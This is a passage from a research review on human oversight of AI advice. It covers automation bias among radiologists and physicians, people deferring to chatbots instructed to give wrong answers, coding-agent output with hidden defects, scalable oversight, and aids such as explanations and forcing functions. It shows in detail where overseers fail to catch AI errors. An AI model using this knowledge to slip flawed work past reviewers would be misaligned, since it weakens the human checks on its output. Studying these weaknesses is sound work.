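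Over the 40 mammograms, the average inexperienced reader corrected two or three wrong suggestions but replaced five or six right ones with wrong answers. The average very experienced reader corrected five or six and introduced five errors. The very experienced readers were therefore right about 71% of the time, only slightly more than the 70% they would have scored by copying every suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a clearer success among very experienced readers, in a smaller study that does include unaided readings. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, and on some of the scans the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI, but only 23% of the time with the false mark.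 The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

The three groups read these scans about equally well when they worked alone, so greater skill at reading them does not explain why the experts resisted the false marks. The experts may have known what typically fools such software, or they may have paid little attention to the AI. Their response to its correct marks would help show which explanation is right. The result is also based on only 30 readings per group.

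In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of the improvement disappeared when the model's output was biased.

### Advice from language models

An early trial found that doctors made too little use of good advice from an AI. In 2024, researchers gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4, then a leading language model, alongside their usual reference sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, these physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which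 physicians with AI did better than physicians with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

The trials above did not plant errors, but *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did. This randomised trial, which began in June 2025, gave physicians trained in AI either erroneous or error-free recommendations. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants in two groups. This comparison isolates the effect of the errors, but without an unaided group it can't show whether doctors do worse with flawed AI advice than with none.

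*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) makes that comparison within the same people. In it, 46 physicians gave 736 answers unaided and again with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The cases where physician and model disagreed are more informative about the premise:

- When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the advice 64.6% of the time.
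- When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the advice 64.3% of the time, and so failed to adopt it in about 36% of cases.

This is close to a direct measure of the premise's third step, in which the overseer and the algorithm disagree and the overseer has to decide who is wrong. The physicians kept their own diagnosis 1.8 times as often when the model's advice was wrong as when it was right. If they had been guessing, the two rates would have been equal, so they had some idea of who was mistaken. But they also gave up a correct diagnosis in about a third of the cases in which they could have caught the model's error.

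Whether physicians followed the model's advice depended partly on whether it cited a source. When the answer came with a supporting source, they adopted 77% of the right advice but resisted only 35% of the wrong advice. Without a source, they adopted 34% of the right advice and resisted 92% of the wrong advice. The answers with and without sources may have differed in other ways, but citations seem to have made physicians more willing to accept both right and wrong advice.

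### How radiologists weigh a prediction against their own reading

While these studies record whether doctors followed advice, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight doctors gave it. In the experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays. The AI was a 2019 algorithm that gives a probability for each condition, and its errors were real, not planted by the researchers. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

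Each radiologist always saw the X-ray. The researchers added the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, in a random order. The AI used only the X-ray, so the history gave the radiologists information that the AI didn't have.

The AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its prediction moved their estimates about 18% closer to it, but had almost no effect on their average accuracy, because they improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

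To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients both with and without the AI. They compared three quantities for each case:

1. The radiologist's own estimate, made without the AI. Since one reading is noisy, the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same case to correct for that.
2. The strength of the AI's evidence. They estimated this from how often the condition was present at each level of the AI's prediction, with or without taking the radiologist's own estimate into account.
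3. The estimate the radiologist gave after seeing the AI's prediction.

They then fitted this equation, where the odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × AI's evidence + d × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. Someone who combines the information correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts as the AI's evidence only what it adds to her own reading. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*.

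Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence that should multiply the odds by six. She should then raise her estimate to 60%, but the estimated weights imply that she would raise it only to 32%.

But the radiologist's and the algorithm's assessments are not independent, because both are based on the same X-ray. The version in which radiologists ignore this overlap fit best, and the researchers could statistically reject the two versions in which they allow for it. Economists call a simple form of this mistake *correlation neglect*. It can move an estimate in the wrong direction. For example, if 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it, that prediction alone is a reason to raise one's estimate. But a radiologist who has noticed a suspicious shadow should expect the algorithm to detect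 it too and perhaps predict 60%. A prediction of only 30% is then a reason to lower her estimate, but if she ignores the overlap, she raises it.

The researchers estimated that in 22.5% of assessments, seeing the AI's prediction increased the radiologists' error, although it would have reduced the error of someone who combined the information correctly.

The two mistakes partly offset each other, because counting the same evidence twice does less damage when a person gives it little weight. The underweighting remains in a version of the analysis that allows for the overlap and for the patient's other conditions, with weights of 0.53 for the AI and 1.02 for the radiologist's own reading. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which compares these data with a newer experiment on AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect in both.

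Radiologists underweighted AI in this experiment, but those in the mammography study readily followed wrong suggestions. The contrast may partly reflect how the studies were designed. Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists a single category and chose which suggestions would be wrong, while this experiment gave them a probability. But the same doctor can also make both mistakes. If she moves part of the way towards every prediction, she moves too little when the prediction is right and too far when it is wrong. Trusting the AI more would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, so to solve both she would have to know which predictions to trust.

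Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists gained from the AI, according to a later analysis of the data that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Another analysis found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately. Overseers need this self-knowledge to weigh their own judgement against the AI's, and years of practice don't necessarily provide it.

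The radiologists' own readings contained information that the AI's predictions lacked, and the radiologists outperformed the AI on cases where it was uncertain. But they did best on those cases when they had not seen the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital should leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and should rarely show a radiologist the AI's prediction.

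### Reading the case before seeing the advice

There is good reason to think the order matters. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which AI prompts that missed a cancer cut the share of cancers that readers found from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and for a shorter time. Someone who stops searching because the AI has found nothing has no judgement of her own to compare with the advice. A doctor who had to finish her own reading before seeing the advice would at least have searched the whole image.

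So far, having doctors assess a case before they see the AI's output has shown little or no measured benefit. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists assessed all 50 patients without the AI before seeing any predictions. The researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnoses. In this group, they could not fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading a case twice, so they relied on the other groups to rule out an effect of practice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who used AI outperformed those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion.

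The physicians in the language-model study could compare the model's advice with their own answers, but they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the advice was different.

Earlier advice shaped people's later guesses in the dot-guessing experiment, but the radiologists avoided this problem. Some of them saw the same patients again after at least two weeks, and the AI's predictions from an earlier session had no detectable effect on their new estimates. This result covers only memory of particular patients, so the AI may still have changed their general sense of what a suspicious X-ray looks like.

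### Planted errors and real ones

Wrong advice was unusually common in these experiments. It made up 12 of the 40 suggestions given to the mammography readers and half of the AI predictions that Jabbour and colleagues showed participants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the system and set its error rate.

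The high rate of wrong suggestions inflates the total harm. The inexperienced mammography readers were right in about 62% of the 40 cases. They would have been right in about 78% if only one suggestion in 50 had been wrong and they had responded to correct and wrong suggestions as they did before.

The experiments probably overstate the hit rate, the share of wrong suggestions that doctors catch. Doctors who see a wrong suggestion every few cases have reason to stay alert. When errors are rare, it makes sense to require stronger evidence before objecting, so a doctor who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions in a row may catch fewer errors. On the other hand, participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, so they may take less care than they would in practice.

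A model's real errors may also cluster on scans that doctors find hard, whereas a researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy scan. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a model that made its own mistakes. With AI assistance, their accuracy improved more often than it fell. It fell in only 0.6% of observations, and in 0.2% they abandoned a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one.

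These low percentages count all observations, including those where the model was right, so they don't measure how often the pathologists missed its errors. The pathologists' diagnosis matched a wrong prediction 93 times, and in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without the AI. The model did little harm in these cases, but the pathologists didn't catch its errors either. Because of such shared errors, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that health systems audit how much their doctors' and models' mistakes overlap.

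## Experiments with language models and AI agents

A radiologist can look at a scan and form a view before seeing a model's output, but someone who asks a language model to summarise a 200-page file usually can't do the same, because they are using the model to avoid reading the file.

Suppose the child-protection agency replaces its risk score with a language model that reads a family's records and writes a page ending in a recommendation. A caseworker who hasn't read the records gets her only view of the family from that page. The first step of the premise, forming her own view, is then missing, so she can't take the second, noticing where the model's output differs from it. She may still spot a contradiction or an impossible date, but she couldn't tell from the page if the model had left out a worrying report from a home visit.

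*AI agents* carry out a series of steps, such as searching records, filling in forms and sending letters, and then hand over the result. The overseer may see only the last step. If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, about a third of finished jobs contain at least one error.

### People who would have said "I don't know"

An overseer who has not formed her own judgement can say that she doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong.

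In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared on the screen unasked, the rates were 35% without AI and 1% with it. Where no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for people with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have got right alone. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

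Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the experiment where every question came with a reminder of these payoffs, people with AI still declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Under this payment rule, participants gain on average by answering whenever their chance of being right is above 50%, and those with AI and money at stake put their confidence at about 74. Answering made sense given what they believed, and their mistake was to believe the advice. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people fail to recognise wrong advice than that they become reckless. They don't show what happens when the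 advice is usually right.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny instead of working one out. They gave people seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

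Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The model's age matters little because hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the obvious but wrong answer to others.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8% of the problems right. The 238 people who could consult it got 71.0% right when it had instructions to answer correctly and 31.5% when it had instructions to answer incorrectly. They opened it for about half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

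The 80% overstates how often people stopped thinking, because the wrong answer was the obvious one, which many people also reach without help. Someone who had already thought of 10 cents before reading it in the chatbot's reply did compare two judgements that agreed. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of surrender, because it means that wrong advice led people to miss nearly a third of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

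In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate, but they followed wrong advice about as often as before. In the third, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they were right. The next table covers the problems for which people opened the chatbot. Its last column gives the bell-curve measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, calculated from the percentages in the table.

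| Group | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

People given pay and feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and fewer of its right ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and people chose when to open the chatbot, so the groups may have consulted it on different problems. Even with both pay and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers, and their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

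### A coding agent with hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people oversee an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each had a coding agent write six short functions. Two of the functions were correct. Two had an error that made the automatic tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. The other two passed the tests but had a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

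The researchers distinguish three senses of "oversight". *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which participants rated from 1 to 5. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do, such as reading the code or running their own examples. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect.

The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. The share ranged from 8% for the hardest task to 75% for the easiest, but their confidence varied little. In the first round it averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. They gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 for 79% of the defects they missed, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was sound.

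Nearly all of them did check something. The researchers traced how far the checks got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Any check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| A check aimed at the task's own requirements | 40 |
| A result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. One function was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example in the instructions nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Many participants never ran such a test, and in five tasks they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognize what it meant.

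Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people respectively. People with more experience of AI agents did no better. After participants saw the results for their first three functions, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but targeted their checks better. Practice may explain part of this improvement.

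These were short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant said he would check more if the task were serious. But a third of the functions had a hidden defect and the instructions had warned people about the tests, both of which should have made them more alert than usual.

### Does efficient help weaken later checking?

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an article about AI in American government, reports that in Spatola's own research, people came over time to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their thinking. This habit made them worse at detecting "even obvious errors" when the system later gave wrong guidance.

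If that is right, an agency could weaken its caseworkers' oversight by choosing the tool that saves them the most time. But the article gives no figures and does not describe the task or the participants, so readers can't judge how large the effect was or how long it lasted.

MIT Media Lab's *your brain on ai* describes an experiment in which people used a chatbot to identify fake news. It reports that their accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher while the chatbot was helping them, but that they were later 15% worse without it than they had been before using it. The experiment measures what people can do alone, which matters for an overseer who needs her own judgement, but it doesn't test whether they notice the chatbot's mistakes.

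The coding study measured, over a much shorter time, how often people caught mistakes. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a function that had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. A single success may therefore be enough to make people less alert, though the second figure comes from only six people. The study also didn't compare efficient help with slower help. To test Spatola's claim, researchers would have to randomly assign people to efficient or slower help for a while, then plant the same errors in both.

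### When the model is more accurate than the overseer

Some critics expect overseers to lose all ability to tell when an algorithm is wrong as AI systems surpass them. An overseer's disagreement with an algorithm is weaker evidence of an error when the algorithm is more accurate than she is, and in the extreme case she would have no information that the model lacks.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, give this argument some support. They study *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model could alone. This had looked like successful oversight. On factual questions, however, people who went beyond one exchange with the model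 were less likely to be right, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. The reanalysis suggests that some of the success came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy does better than the person or the model alone without anyone detecting an error, but only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

That advantage had become small in a later study with a 2025 model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), more than 420 online participants answered questions that tested their knowledge and their ability to read long documents and detect deception. On 952 test questions, the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, and GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so the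 participants could have corrected about three in ten of the model's errors. They could have corrected about half if their errors had been independent of the model's.

Using even this overlap requires knowing when to trust the people. Xu and colleagues tried to decide this from how confident the people and the model were. The best method raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than random guessing for telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

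The researchers also tested whether assistance helps when the model is unsure. On 122 low-confidence questions, they showed people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong, but the second gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.213).

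Xu and colleagues conclude that people mainly adopted correct suggestions and seldom overrode wrong ones. They see this as over-reliance. They also observed that people favoured the model's first suggestion even when the second was right. Still, wrong suggestions did not lower people's accuracy on average, perhaps because it was already low. Without help, people had been right on only about a quarter of the questions that the model got wrong. The samples are also too small to show how different the two gains are.

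All the participants were lay people, and experts might have contributed more. But even these participants did slightly better than the model, 83.3% against 81.7%, when judging whether an AI was acting deceptively in one set of conversations. Xu and colleagues report that people and the model caught different kinds of warning sign.

### Checking an answer and producing one

An overseer can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without working out her own. Solving a sudoku may take half an hour, but checking a finished one takes a minute or two. If most work were also this much easier to check than to do, people could go on overseeing systems that are much better at it than they are.

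Overseers can tell that an answer is wrong when it breaks a rule they know and can test. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the question. Similarly, a person who could not have written the refund function can still see that the balance is wrong. Checking is also easier when a model points to something specific in a long text. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier in this way.

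But an overseer may not think of the right check, even if it is easy to carry out. One failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a defective program can pass any number of tests, so the overseer has to guess where an error might be. That takes some of the knowledge needed to write the program, which may be why advanced programmers fixed more defects. People may also skip easy checks. Shaw and Nave's participants could have tested the chatbot's answers with a little arithmetic, but they followed most of the wrong ones.

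Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when both require the same knowledge or work. For example, someone has to read the whole file to make sure a summary leaves out nothing important. Looking things up does not always help either. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues with a 2023 version of GPT-4, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

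An overseer may have nothing to check a forecast against until the outcome is known. If the model's page cites a police report, the caseworker can open the report and compare the two. If the page concludes that the child is at low risk, she can check the facts behind that conclusion, but she has to assess the family to judge whether the conclusion is right.

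## Experiments on explanations, feedback and other aids

Most participants in the experiments so far had little to rely on besides the advice and their own judgement. Defenders of human oversight can reply that overseers would detect errors if they had the right support, such as explanations, confidence levels or training.

To test that reply, we have to look at how people respond to both right and wrong advice, because an aid may change how readily they object without making them better at telling the two apart.

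### Explanations

An explanation shows the overseer what an output is based on, in the hope that bad reasoning will give a wrong output away.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes an experiment in which explaining an AI's recommendations mostly failed to improve people's decisions. Online workers, about 100 per group, judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. They saw recommendations and confidence scores from an AI that was right on 84% of the reviews. Some groups also saw the words that had most influenced each recommendation. People were right 89% of the time without these highlights and 88% with them. The researchers found no significant improvement for book reviews or law-school admission questions either, even with explanations they had prepared by hand.

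These averages combine two opposite effects. Explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but, for beer reviews and law-school questions, less accurate when it was wrong. People became more likely to agree with the AI but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Explanations also did little to stop a biased model's predictions from misleading the clinicians who saw them.

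An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, while their confidence rose. The study was small (its test statistics imply 27 participants).

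*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports more success in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which ran through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the line made no clear difference. In large mazes, which took a long time to solve, it reduced over-reliance. Accuracy also rose, so people were not just rejecting more advice. Written directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information but did not help, because following them took too much work. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Higher pay also reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos concludes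 that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, which fits the difference between the mazes and the reviews. A line through a wall proves that the suggested route is wrong, but a highlighted "delicious" doesn't prove that a beer review is positive overall. Fok argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. In the maze experiments, every wrong answer also came with a visibly wrong explanation, which no one can guarantee for a real model.

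A list of reasons has the same limit for the caseworker. If the list names three earlier reports, she can check whether they concern the right child, but not whether the algorithm gives them too much weight.

Examples may work better than lists of reasons. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they made predictions with an AI's help. Scores showing how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction increased over-reliance. Over-reliance fell when people instead saw two similar past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. With these examples, people working with the AI did better than either did alone.

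Chen and colleagues observed that people overrode the AI when they had a strong view of the outcome themselves, when they saw that it had relied on an implausible feature, or when they inferred that it handled this kind of case badly. The past cases helped with that inference, since an AI that was wrong about two similar people may be wrong about this one. These cases give overseers a little outcome feedback, so the agency needs to know how they turned out. The participants were mostly technical staff and researchers, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning.

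### Disclosing the system's accuracy

An overseer who knows how often a system is right does not have to infer its accuracy from how often it agrees with them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested how people use information about a system's accuracy. The 545 American participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. For each of five transcripts, participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it.

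The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Half the participants learned this number before deciding whether to switch.

| AI right on | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in accuracy, hidden | Change in accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 2 of 5 | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
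| 3 of 5 | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When people weren't told how accurate the AI was, they switched about equally often whichever adviser they had. They expected the AI to be right on about three transcripts in five, so telling them its accuracy changed their behaviour only when it was lower than that.

Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the worst adviser from reducing people's accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the two groups ended up almost equal, at 26% right without disclosure and 25% with it. Accuracy fell in the group without disclosure because that group happened to start higher, at about 31%. The drop in switching is stronger evidence that people used the disclosed figure.

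People who knew how accurate their AI was did not use that information fully. An AI that is right on one transcript in five does worse than a random pick among three contestants, yet people who knew their AI was this inaccurate still switched to its guess on 14% of transcripts. People who knew their AI was right on three transcripts in five ended up right 46% of the time, but would have been right 60% of the time if they had always copied it.

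People can use an accuracy figure to decide how much to rely on a system overall, but not to identify which of its answers are wrong. The figure here was also unusually good, because it described exactly the five transcripts the participant saw. An agency's figure would come from earlier cases, perhaps from another region.

Accuracy figures may be more useful to whoever selects the system. In Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), *When Life Gives You AI*, participants could delegate predictions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When they saw each system's accuracy, they avoided most of the poor ones, but they delegated no more often. A group that also saw a measure of data quality, and so had full information, delegated only about 58% of its predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time. It earned about 20% less than it would have by delegating them all.

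### Displayed confidence

Unlike an accuracy figure, a confidence level varies from case to case, so it can point to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In the beer-review experiment, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence levels. An overseer who checked only those 25 could in principle have caught all seven.

To benefit from seeing an AI's confidence, an overseer also has to know the right answer when the AI is unsure. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) reports that people who saw confidence levels relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, as they should, but that their decisions were no more accurate. This could happen if the same cases are hard for both people and the AI. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people matched their decisions to the AI's uncertainty better when they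 saw it as a corrected frequency (such as "right in 7 of 10 such cases"). No form of display made them less likely to switch to a wrong suggestion.

Confidence levels can also be wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI. The AI had the same 70% accuracy for every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. With the accurate 70% display, the AI's help raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points. The gain was 7.2 points with the overconfident 80% display, which led people to follow more wrong advice, and 6.5 points with the underconfident 60% display, which led them to reject more correct advice.

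Only about a quarter of participants with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. The experiment shows that a misleading confidence display does harm, but it had no group without a display, so it doesn't show whether an accurate one is better than none.

The overseer's confidence in herself matters too, because she has to weigh it against the system's. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to match people's self-confidence to their accuracy. Their joint performance with the AI improved, and some aspects of their reliance on it became more rational. This supports the theoretical point that overriding helps only if the overseer knows on which cases she is likely to be right.

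### A required first judgement and other forced pauses

Designers can also interrupt overseers before they accept advice. They can delay the advice, ask the overseer why it might be wrong, or make her commit to her own answer first. Researchers call these devices *cognitive forcing functions*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

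*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that such devices reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, and people tended to like the designs less when those designs helped them perform better. Staff might therefore press an agency to remove the most effective version.

Some experiments found no such benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing devices failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In Green and Chen's experiments, people made slightly better predictions about defendants and borrowers when they had to make their own forecast first, but Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from this among radiologists.

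Data from *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) show that making a first judgement may do little by itself to help people tell when an AI is wrong. Participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then saw the AI's answer with highlighted words and decided again. The AI was right on eight reviews out of ten. Among the 177 people who later received training, those who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 38% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

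Those rates are close to what people would produce by deciding at random when to switch. They are imprecise, because each person saw only two wrong answers in that batch of ten. Still, these people had taken the first two steps of the premise, forming their own judgement and noticing that it differed from the algorithm's, but could not take the third.

### Warnings and training with known errors

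A warning about automation bias is the easiest aid to provide, and the closest to Article 14's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of the tendency. In theory, it only lowers their threshold for objecting.

Li and colleagues tested a much stronger aid in a second experiment with 126 new participants. During practice, they told people whether their AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave them the correct answer after each photograph, and reported the AI's overall score. About three quarters now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed less incorrect advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly. People with the underconfident AI kept rejecting correct advice. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also knew which way their AI was biased, but the AI still influenced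 whom they chose.

A general reminder contains less information than either of these warnings because it does not tell the overseer which way this system errs. It might still help someone who has stopped checking, but these experiments did not test that.

Training can also let people practise on real mistakes. A study by He and colleagues gave its 177 participants eight reviews to "debug" between two batches of ten. For each of the eight, people said whether the AI's answer was right and corrected the highlighted words that had misled it. They then learned whether they had been right and which highlights they had missed. The exercise was meant to teach them that both the AI's answers and its explanations could be wrong.

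After the training, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 30% of the time when it was right, down from 38%, and 39% of the time when it was wrong, up from 36%. Overall accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. People had become less willing to accept help from a system that outperformed them, and their ability to detect its errors had not improved.

He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it. Acceptance of correct advice fell most, from 43% to 29%, in the group that saw the worst examples first. The mix of examples may also have misled people, because the AI was wrong on half the training reviews but on only a fifth of the others. Participants already thought the AI was right on about six reviews in ten, when it was actually right on eight.

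However, the training may not have caused the decline. A further 57 people did the same eight reviews without corrections or feedback, and their reliance did not differ significantly from that of the trained groups. Fatigue could explain some of the decline, as the session took 51 minutes on average. The result is evidence against this short course, and it suggests that trainers who use planted errors should tell people how common errors really are. Months of practice on well-chosen cases might still help.

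### Outcome feedback

Outcome feedback shows an overseer how accurate she and the system are, and can reveal what kinds of case each gets wrong. It has the best results of these aids, though they are inconsistent. People guessing numbers of dots did much better when they received the true number as feedback. Shaw and Nave's participants got better at separating a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when they received both feedback and pay. But people who forecast whether defendants would return to court did worse after seeing outcomes.

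Explanations made the workers who judged beer reviews more likely to accept wrong advice, even though they received feedback after every review on whether they had been right. With book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could correctly judge these reviews without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing the AI make such clear mistakes taught participants to rely on it less. Such feedback may help most where errors are already easy to see.

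### Averages over many experiments

The results of a single experiment depend on its task, so a pooled estimate is a useful check. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

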